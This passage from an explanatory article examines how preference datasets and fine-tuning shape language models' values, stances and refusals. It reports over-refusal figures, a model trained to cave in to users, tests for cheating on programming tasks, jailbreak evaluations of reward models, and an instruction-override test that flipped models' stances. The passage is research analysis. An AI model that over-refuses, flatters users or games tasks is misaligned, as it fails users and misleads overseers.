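$$P(\text{A chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma \ell),$$

where $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the answers, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the labels. Including length keeps features that are common in long answers from getting credit for their length.

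The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate, which is answer A's chance of winning when it has more of the feature than answer B, minus its chance when it has less. They shuffled the order of the answers, so a change of −14 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other answer 57%.

On average, the features achieve 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting labels. The share is 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the features leave out most of what a reward model can learn from Anthropic's raters. This may be partly because the method uses the answers without the prompts. In a separate test, adding information about how answers related to their prompts improved predictions for HH-RLHF more than for the average dataset.

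The researchers also checked the features against the reasons some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one feature active in that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The features correlate with raters' preferences but may not cause them. LMArena visitors may dislike something else about the answers that refuse, and the regression controls only for length. But a reward model also learns from correlations, so a feature can shape a model even if raters chose for another reason.

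### Where the raters conflict

These are some of the effects Movva and colleagues found:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
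| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting: headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving detailed guidance | +3 | 11% |

The datasets disagree most sharply over refusals. Raters for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF tended to choose refusals when a request was harmful, while LMArena visitors voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else the method found. The Tulu 3 result may simply reflect how GPT-4o labelled that data, using a rubric adapted from UltraFeedback's, which rewards following instructions and has no score for harm.

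The raters also disagree about tone. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers had GPT-5 mini look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but had the largest negative effect of any feature in PRISM. Reddit users liked answers that stressed harms and drawbacks, while Community Alignment raters marked such answers down. The joke feature learned from Reddit's own data adds only three points, though, so the conflict over jokes is much weaker than the one over refusals.

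The datasets do agree on some things. Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting tend to win throughout, although neither says much about values.

On "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", the raters might also be closer to agreement than they appear in the table. PRISM raters marked down definitive opinions by 8 points and also marked down refusals to give any opinion, so they would probably prefer a neutral account of both camps to either of our two answers. HH-RLHF raters marked down uncertain or deflecting answers by 14 points, and LMArena visitors disliked cautious, noncommittal ones. The raters may well agree that a model shouldn't dodge a political question, even if they disagree about helping with a crime.

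### A preference is not always a value

The labels in Community Alignment may not reflect the raters' values. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left. This is probably because the answers brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. For example, when one user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. A reward model trained on such pairs could still learn to penalise sustainability, even on questions where it matters.

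Individual raters also differed from the average. The estimates for individual raters imply that roughly one in ten leaned towards the sustainable answer, and the effect varied with raters' country and politics. Raters split most widely over formatting, with about 18% preferring paragraphs to lists and a strong majority preferring lists.

Different prompts could explain some of the conflict between datasets too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that when users make claims, the claims in HH-RLHF are mostly factual, while Community Alignment has relatively more moral and interpersonal ones. The refused requests also differ. Anthropic's workers asked for help with things like robbing a bank because their task was to provoke the model. LMArena visitors chose their own prompts, and presumably many wanted an answer. One refused request that Movva and colleagues print is for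 a fictional interview with a plane crash survivor that hints she ate the other passengers. A person could reasonably want a model to write that story and refuse to help with the robbery.

Having the same people rate pairs from several datasets would show how much of the conflict comes from the raters. Movva and colleagues didn't do this, so their results are stronger evidence that the labels conflict than that the raters do.

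### Changing a thousand labels

The researchers also tested the effect of overruling the LMArena visitors. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the data with and without the swaps.

On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, the model trained on the original votes picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After 1,000 swaps, its score rose to 46.2%. Changes in its scores on the test's other subjects, including mathematics and instruction-following, were within the margin of error.

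This is close to the comparison that the definition of moral authorship calls for, because only the labels changed, not the prompts or answers. Another plausible group of raters, such as Anthropic's workers, might have chosen the new labels. The two LMArena releases hold about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a few researchers changed the reward model's judgments on safety by overruling a small fraction of visitors' votes. However, the experiment did not include training a chatbot with the reward model.

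LMArena also uses its votes to rank finished models. When the same 1,000 labels were swapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's rating scale and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

### Twenty-one shared reasons

Other research seems to find far more agreement. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in people's preferences.

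The researchers began with 18,319 single-turn English conversations from Chatbot Arena. For each one, they gave GPT-4o both answers and the visitor's choice, and had it list the most likely "stylistic" reasons for that choice. GPT-4o listed 4,469 distinct reasons, then merged them into 230 groups. The researchers kept the 21 groups that applied to at least 1% of the conversations. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

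The 21 groups cover 89% of the 4,469 reasons. As a check, Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people why most raters might have preferred an answer, and these people picked "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. That suggests the list is fairly complete for this website, but the study covers no other dataset. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work by Movva and colleagues, covers six datasets. It found that five to ten concepts account for much of the predictable preference in them, but it did not find that the datasets share the same concepts.

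Both findings can be true because people whose preferences fit the same short list can still want opposite things. GPT-4o had to phrase each reason as wanting more of something, so a visitor who wanted a shorter answer counts under conciseness and one who wanted a longer answer counts under thoroughness. Both are among the 21 categories. Preferences also vary by subject. Humour mattered to visitors asking about the arts and almost never to those asking about computing.

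The 21 categories are also too broad to capture the main conflict, because people can agree on most of what makes an answer well written and still disagree about whether the model should have written it. A refusal and a set of instructions for a crime could both win for clarity. None of the categories covers harm or refusals, probably in part because the researchers asked for stylistic reasons. Yet refusing had the largest negative effect of any feature on later votes from the same website.

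### What a mixture of raters prefers

Developers who pool datasets usually train the reward model on the labels without information about who supplied them or what instructions those people followed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that, with hidden context, training with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons between every pair of answers.

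Suppose that 60% of raters rank a refusal on immigration first, a balanced account second and a compliance last. The other 40% rank the balanced account first, the compliance second and the refusal last. The win rates are:

| Answer | Against refusal | Against balanced account | Against compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced account | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
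| Compliance | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the balanced account first, the refusal second and the compliance last, an order that no rater in either group holds. The result also depends on which answers the developer included. Without the compliance, the refusal would beat the balanced account 60 to 40, even if every rater's preferences stayed the same.

HH-RLHF is a mixture in this sense, because workers labelled its two halves for different goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, each paired with one safe and one harmful answer. The model trained on the helpful half scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on the harmless half 3.7%, and the combined one 25.1%. The combined model therefore ranked safe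 and harmful answers in a way that neither half's labels would have produced alone.

The proportions in which datasets are mixed could matter a lot. In the earlier worked example, a 57% win rate for refusals, the same as in HH-RLHF, led to a refusal rate of about 69%. On LMArena, refusals win about 35% of the time. If both groups of raters had judged the same kind of prompt, an equal mixture of the two datasets would lower the refusal rate to about 2%, and a mixture with three HH-RLHF pairs for every LMArena pair would still keep it below 20%.

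Real mixtures of datasets don't necessarily average out so completely, because a prompt often shows which dataset it came from. A model can learn to refuse help with a robbery and still write the plane crash story. *MiCRo* (2025) explicitly models this dependence on the prompt. It learns several reward functions, one for each group of raters with similar preferences, and weights them according to the prompt.

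Siththaranjan and colleagues instead predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range when the labels conflict. They judge each answer by the low end of its range. In one version of the method, this cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing any labels or making the model less accurate about helpfulness.

Mixing datasets doesn't necessarily give their raters equal influence, either. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong and colleagues pooled ten datasets to train a reward model. HH-RLHF supplied about 34% of the prompts and UltraFeedback 19%. But UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, and the researchers used every comparison between them except ties and those they filtered out. This raised UltraFeedback's share to 40% of the pairs, while HH-RLHF's fell to 14%. GPT-4  supplied the labels for UltraFeedback and four smaller datasets, which together made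 up 62% of all labels, although many of the labels in those four concern mathematics and code.

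## What preference training adds to values learned earlier

Before a model is trained on the preference pairs in HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, it already has ways of answering a question about immigration. Pretraining has shaped its answers, and supervised fine-tuning has shown it how an assistant replies. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven pretrained models already encoded five separate kinds of moral concern, and that later training adjusted this structure but did not create it. The raters behind a preference dataset are therefore responsible only for the changes that preference training makes.

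Bhatia and colleagues measured those changes throughout training. They took prompts that people in 75 countries had written for PRISM, had GPT-4o reword any statements as questions, and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular intervals, the model answered each of the 550 questions five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these estimates by topic. If a model's average support for immigration goes from 0.30 to 0.45, its stance has drifted by 0.15. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 92% of them.

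### Fine-tuning sets the starting stance

The experiment began with pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each on one of two public datasets. WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000, which an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had generated from 175 tasks written by people. Both datasets were made mainly to help models follow instructions.

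Training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. These changes were in line with the training data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

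### How small is a "minimal" drift?

Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. For UltraFeedback they used Argilla's cleaned pairs, so the chosen answers are the ones with the best average across GPT-4's four ratings. They conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift". Their own figures for UltraFeedback are less tidy:

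| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

The 0.27 rise in support for climate action is too large to call minimal, since the paper treats 0.38 as a large effect of fine-tuning. The paper doesn't name the model behind these figures, but the surrounding text is about Llama 3 3B after fine-tuning on WildChat. If that is the model, SimPO undid nearly half of the neutrality on immigration that the model had gained from WildChat, and PPO and DPO undid between a quarter and a third.

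The figures have no margins of error, and with 50 questions per topic, a change of 0.05 could easily be chance. But neutrality fell in all nine combinations of topic and method, as one would expect from UltraFeedback's rubric, which favours confident answers over refusals. Under PPO and SimPO, almost all of the lost neutrality became support. Under DPO, most of it became opposition on immigration and climate action, where opposition rose by 0.10 each time, while on abortion it split about evenly between support and opposition.

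The limit on answer length could also explain this result. The researchers cut every answer off at 256 tokens, and UltraFeedback rewards long answers. A model that learned to write at length might set out the case for climate action first and be cut off before it reached the case against, making a balanced answer look supportive. Comparing the length of answers before and after training would help settle this.

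There is less evidence that stances stay stable under HH-RLHF. The paper shows a graph for abortion, where stances barely change, and reports that other topics look similar without giving numbers. Abortion was also the topic on which UltraFeedback changed support least under PPO and SimPO.

So fine-tuning had the larger effect in this experiment, but UltraFeedback pushed back against it by an amount that a user might well notice.

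### Measuring the value gap

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that preference training changed little because the chosen and rejected answers mostly express the same values. To measure the value gap between the two answers in a pair, they had GPT-4o estimate each answer's stance as a set of probabilities, then calculated the distance between the two sets.

Suppose the chosen answer on immigration has probabilities of 0.7 for support, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose, and the rejected answer has 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance between them is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}$, or about 0.14. If one answer instead has 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the other has 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the distance is about 1.27. The largest possible distance is 1.41. In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most of the relevant pairs had distances close to zero.

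The distance between two answers doesn't show which one raters preferred, though, and that preference decides what a model learns. In a set of 100 pairs on immigration, for example, both answers might take the same side in 80 pairs, while in the other 20 one answer supports immigration and one opposes it. The distances are the same whichever answers raters prefer. But if raters preferred the supportive answer in ten of those 20 pairs, the labels favour neither side, and if they preferred it in all 20, the labels consistently favour support.

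Small distances between chosen and rejected answers can also add up. If the chosen answer in every pair is slightly less neutral than the rejected one, as in the 0.14 example, each pair appears almost free of values, but together they train the model to be less neutral. The steady fall in neutrality after training on UltraFeedback is consistent with such a gap.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, counted pairs in a way that does record direction. They pooled HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer 2, then had a small Mistral model list the values that each answer expresses. For 15 values, they counted the pairs in which only one of the two answers expresses the value. Their counts give these win rates:

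| Value | Pairs where only one answer expresses it | How often that answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 51% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 51% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 38% |
| Violence | 637 | 36% |

For 13 of the 15 values, raters preferred the response expressing the value between 45% and 52% of the time. The exceptions were deception and violence, which raters marked down more clearly. Many pairs therefore differ in the values they express, but for most values, the labels for and against nearly balance.

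The true win rates may be further from 50% than the measured ones, because random tagging errors pull a win rate towards 50%. Human annotators found empathy in only 38% of the answers the Mistral model tagged with it. Pooling the datasets could also hide conflicts, if one dataset's raters rewarded a value and another's punished it.

A narrow gap can still have a large effect. A 45% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of −0.2. With a β of 0.1, training to completion would cut the odds of the losing kind of answer to about a seventh of their starting value. The models in these experiments changed less, probably because real runs stop earlier and most of their updates go to pairs that differ in length, detail or accuracy.

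### Pairs written to disagree

Bhatia and colleagues tested what preference training can do when the chosen and rejected answers take widely different stances. They took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and instructed Qwen2.5 72B to write two answers to each, one strongly supporting a position and one strongly opposing it. They trained some models with the supportive answers labelled as chosen and others with the labels reversed.

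The table gives the change in whichever stance the labels favoured, for Llama 3 3B after each kind of fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Topic | Stance the labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| WildChat | Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| WildChat | Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| WildChat | Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
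| Alpaca | Immigration | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca | Immigration | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |
| Alpaca | Abortion | Support | +0.11 | +0.41 | +0.14 |
| Alpaca | Abortion | Oppose | +0.35 | +0.68 | +0.07 |

With DPO, the labels could make the WildChat model almost entirely for or against abortion. Its final level of support differed by 0.89 between the two sets of labels. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the difference directly measures the labels' effect. This is an extreme case, because the researchers reversed every label and a model had written the answers to be as one-sided as possible.

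The researchers interpret their immigration results as a sign that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and only partly instils others. The abortion results don't fit this interpretation well. The WildChat model's neutrality fell by 86 percentage points, so it must have started at least 86% neutral, yet it ended up at least 90% opposed. On the death penalty, opposing labels raised opposition by 0.81, while supporting labels raised support by only 0.30. How far a model moves seems to depend on the topic as much as on where it started.

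PPO appears to have almost no effect in the top half of the table, and Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to its penalty for moving away from the base model. The Alpaca results suggest that the penalty can't be the whole reason. PPO with labels that favoured opposition moved the Alpaca model by 0.37 on immigration, more than DPO did. PPO learns from answers that the model itself produces during training, and a model that nearly always answers neutrally rarely produces an anti-immigration argument for the reward model to reward. The Alpaca model took sides more often, so it produced more arguments that could be rewarded.

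These comparisons have two problems. DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which may explain some of the difference between methods. The paper also reports identical drifts for the Alpaca versions of Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B, for every topic and method. Two different models would not match that closely, so one set of figures is probably a copying error, and the Alpaca rows above could belong to the wrong model.

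The value gap explains the DPO results well but fits the PPO results less well. With DPO, support for immigration rose by 0.02 with UltraFeedback and by 0.53 with the opposed pairs. With PPO, support rose by 0.11 with UltraFeedback but did not rise with pairs written to promote it. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so longer training could explain the PPO results, as could a general preference for answers that engage with the question.

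### Why fine-tuning replaces a stance and DPO adjusts it

The mathematics of the two kinds of training suggests one reason why supervised fine-tuning has such a strong effect. Suppose a model refuses to discuss immigration 10% of the time and is then trained on data that favors refusal and compliance equally. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the examples, so a completed run would leave it refusing half the time, whatever its starting rate. In DPO, a refusal that wins half its comparisons has a reward gap of zero, so under the formula the model would still refuse 10% of the time.

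Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used American survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. First they fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of answers that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. The resulting models agreed with Democrats from 0% to 99% of the time, counting only answers that matched one of the two parties. Then they trained each copy again on every mixture.

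A second round of fine-tuning brought all 11 models back to an even split when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. It brought the most partisan models back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. The formula also predicts this. With a β of 0.1, if a model gives an answer 1% of the time, the labels must favour that answer by about 61 to 39 before the model gives it half the time.

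On questions that the training data covered, both methods also made the models more lopsided than the mixtures they were trained on. A modest majority among the people or models behind a dataset can therefore become a larger one in a model trained on it. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before they answered.

These models picked numbered options after training on explicit opinions, so the exact proportions won't carry over to a chatbot that writes essays after training on UltraFeedback. But it is probably still true that raters who want to change a model's stance through DPO have to outweigh the stance it already has, while people who write new examples for it to imitate can replace that stance.

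### Steering with pairs that already exist

The opposed pairs were artificial, so Arora and colleagues tested whether ordinary preference data, once sorted by value, could also change the values a model expresses. For each of their 15 values, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the value and swapped the labels where necessary so that this answer was always the preferred one. They used DPO to train separate models for each value, then had them write on 212 political issues and counted how often the value appeared. For comparison, they also used a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell the model to express the value.

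These are average percentages across the 15 values:

| Starting model | Neither | DPO only | System prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 1.4 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 3.0 | 4.1 | 33.8 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's finished chat model | 2.8 | 4.3 | 16.2 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, pretrained | 1.6 | 10.5 | 1.9 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, finished chat model | 2.8 | 4.5 | 42.9 | 48.8 |

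DPO alone raised the figure by 7 to 9 percentage points in these pretrained models, but by less than 2 in models that had already been fine-tuned. This is consistent with Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that a model is harder to change with preference data once it has learned how to answer. Some of the gain in the pretrained models may come from learning to answer properly, which gives them more chances to express any value at all.

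A line of instructions changed the values a model expressed far more than training on thousands of relabelled preference pairs did. Anyone who deploys a fine-tuned open model can therefore have more influence over the values it expresses in a given conversation than the raters who helped train it, at least for general traits such as creativity or fairness.

The study also helps clarify a puzzling result from Bhatia and colleagues, who reported that DPO moved models less when β was smaller. When Arora and colleagues tried four values of β with the learning rate fixed, 12 of the 15 traits appeared most often at the smallest value, as the DPO formula predicts.

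Training for one value also changed others. Models trained for creativity talked more about innovation, and models trained for justice talked more about fairness. All the value-trained models expressed more empathy and validated users more. Models trained for honesty or empathy refused more harmful requests, while those trained for violence refused fewer, and those trained for creativity fewer still. But the researchers measured these side effects with the training and the system prompt combined, and the prompt may have caused most of them because its effect was much stronger.

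Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried something similar with 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They searched six open preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, for pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to a given value. They found 4,000 pairs for 49 of the values. The other 17 were too rare in the data, so developers who rely on open datasets have little material for teaching them. For the 49, DPO consistently moved models towards the intended value. The researchers had first fine-tuned the models on examples stripped of anything relevant to the 66 values, so the preference labels had less earlier training to counteract than usual.

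The open datasets therefore contain enough preference pairs to push a model in dozens of directions, many of which the original labels didn't favour. In both experiments, whoever selected the pairs and set their labels determined which direction the model moved.

### OpenAI's models as a rival common author

If fine-tuning data has so much influence, it matters who wrote it. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, OpenAI models wrote the answers in both datasets. Zephyr was also trained to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo before it was trained on GPT-4's ratings. Two open chatbots that both decline to discuss immigration may have learned to do so from GPT-3.5, even if they were trained on entirely different preference data or none.

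The researchers looked more closely at 500 of WildChat's neutral examples. In 62% of them the assistant refused or avoided the question, and in the rest it gave a balanced account. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5. OpenAI presumably taught GPT-3.5 this behavior partly through preference training. If so, the judgments of OpenAI's raters reached the WildChat models through ordinary text without preference labels. This makes it hard to separate the influence of fine-tuning from that of preferences, because one developer's preference training can shape the examples another developer uses for fine-tuning.

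OpenAI's models don't have a single set of values to pass on, however. WildChat made Llama 3 3B more neutral on immigration and Alpaca made it more supportive, although OpenAI models wrote the answers in both. The two datasets used different models and different prompts. WildChat contains all kinds of political and provocative questions that people asked ChatGPT, while Alpaca consists of tidy tasks like those an assistant might get at work. The people who wrote or collected the prompts had some influence on which of a model's habits ended up in the data.

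A model can also pick up values from examples that have nothing to do with them. Liu, Xu and colleagues took pairs of models with opposite leanings on party, education or religion, and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, one of which consists of school mathematics problems. They trained smaller models to imitate the answers, then compared the smaller models' responses to survey questions. In every comparison they report, the smaller models trained on answers from a model that leaned towards a group agreed with that group more than those trained on the opposite model's answers. If a developer trains a model on mathematics examples written by another company's model, it might therefore pick up some of that model's opinions too. The researchers had given the original models strong leanings on purpose, so the effect from an ordinary chatbot may be much weaker.

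Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning matters this much in commercial models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post by Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only Google's supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and cheating on programming tasks. The models with only supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished ones, so the later stages seem to have changed little that the tests could detect.

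The researchers warn against applying this result to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. Their comparison also doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. A commenter on the post asked how the pretrained models would have scored, which would be the natural next test. Another suggested that Google might be bad at reinforcement learning for safety, in which case the result reflects one company's methods more than what later training can achieve.

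Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing the fine-tuning examples that show a trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove the trait from the model. The team studied three traits that the fine-tuned Gemini models had and other companies' models lacked, including confusion about the date and a tendency towards negative emotion. Reading the data may not be enough to find out what a model will learn from it, as with the Olmo 3 pairs, which taught a model to cave in to users without containing any examples of it.

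Olmo 3 is also the best counterexample to the idea that fine-tuning fixes a model's values for good. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) tested the model after each stage of training with questions that set two values against each other, and ranked the values by how often the model favored each one. The ranking changed significantly during both fine-tuning and DPO, and much less during the reinforcement learning that followed. Engels also worked on the Gemini study, so a difference in outlook is unlikely to explain why the two results differ. They may differ because Olmo 3's preference pairs set a large model's answers against a tiny one's, which gives DPO a strong and consistent contrast to learn from.

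### What a stance leaves out

The finding that HH-RLHF hardly changes a model's values depends on treating values as stances. GPT-4o was instructed to label an answer neutral if it took neither side or avoided expressing a view, so a refusal counts the same as a careful account of both sides. A model might refuse 60 of 100 questions on abortion, give balanced answers to 20 and take a side on 20. If after preference training it refused 20, gave balanced answers to 60 and still took a side on 20, users would notice a very different assistant, but its neutrality score would be 0.8 both times.

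This gap is serious for HH-RLHF because willingness to refuse is the main difference between the dataset's two halves. A study that counts refusals as neutral could miss much of the rise in refusals that Chehbouni and colleagues found after adding the harmless half. Bhatia and colleagues separated refusals from balanced answers in their sample of WildChat, and doing the same for their trained models' answers would be an easy way to check for such a rise.

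Measuring stance also doesn't capture the reasons behind it. A model that went from supporting immigration because newcomers fill jobs to supporting it because refugees need somewhere to go would show no drift. Averaging over 50 questions can also hide changes, such as when a model becomes more supportive of refugees and less supportive of migrant workers.

Two models with the same stance can also differ in how easily that stance is reversed. Liu, Xu and colleagues told their trained models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. This reversed 14% of the answers that had matched the Democratic majority in models that had leaned Democratic after both of two training stages, and 39% in models that had started neutral and leaned Democratic only after the second. Models that had learned Republican answers first and Democratic ones second resisted the instruction, but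 when the researchers weakened the changes from the final stage, 59% of these models' Democratic answers flipped to Republican ones. A developer who trains such a model further could bring back opinions that no test of its current stance would reveal.

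## The same preference data on different base models

A developer who downloads HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback also has to choose a base model to train on it. If later training only covers up the values left by earlier training, the same preference pairs could produce different values in different base models. Two research groups tested this by training different base models on the same preference data. One examined reward models, and the other examined chat models.

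### Scoring every one-word answer

To make a reward model, a developer takes a language model and replaces its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a score. The rest of the network keeps what it learned earlier until training on preference pairs changes it. That earlier learning helps to predict preferences. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) froze the existing weights of a small Gemma model from Google and trained only new scoring layers, using 400,000 pairs. The reward model matched 63.8% of held-out labels, compared with 72.1% when training could also change the rest of the model.

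In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined what ten reward models value by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Two of the models came from the same developer and had trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "freedom".

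One such pair could be a coincidence, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested six Llama-based and four Gemma-based reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Agency words, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. The psychologists' dictionary contains stems such as "achiev-", which the researchers completed by hand to avoid mistakes such as completing "win-" as "winter".

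The 54 prompts consist of two questions, one asking for the best thing and one for the worst, each in 27 wordings. The wordings vary the adjective, the ending ("ever", "of all time" or "in the world") and the request for a single word. Consistent results across them show that the wording matters little, but not that the pattern would hold for other questions.

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A reward model that just gave high scores to familiar words would not show this reversal.

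The two families' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43). If the ranks follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from a Llama-based model would place agency words higher than one from a Gemma-based model about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included 5 communion words, like "love," and no agency words, like "freedom." The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so communion words were more common in their top ten too.

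A second dictionary covers five moral themes. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For the worst thing, only the difference in care clearly reversed. The family that ranked words about authority, loyalty or sanctity higher for the best thing also ranked them higher for the worst thing, which looks more like a preference for the words themselves than a moral value.

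The ten models also don't allow a clean comparison of families. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and several developers contributed more than one model.

### Finding the difference before preference training

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they started from should already have it. But the values of a purely pretrained model are hard to measure. When Liu, Xu and colleagues gave survey questions to three pretrained models, the models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, because they had not learned the answer format. Christian and colleagues instead measured the probabilities that models gave to 82 agency and communion nouns.

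They found the same split between the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and again between the pretrained versions. The second result is important because Meta and Google had already post-trained the instruction-tuned versions, so a difference that appeared only in those versions could have come from those companies' raters.

The researchers then worked out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The log ratio that DPO treats as a reward can be calculated for any two models, but on its own it gives too much weight to junk. A meaningless token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 1% to 50% gets only 3.9. So Christian and colleagues multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

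$$\text{score}=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. The word in the example now scores about 1.0, and the junk token scores almost zero.

To check the method, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the score ranked all ten at the top. When they compared the ordinary Gemma with Llama on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens, "Love" ranked second to last, and the symbols that make text bold ranked last.

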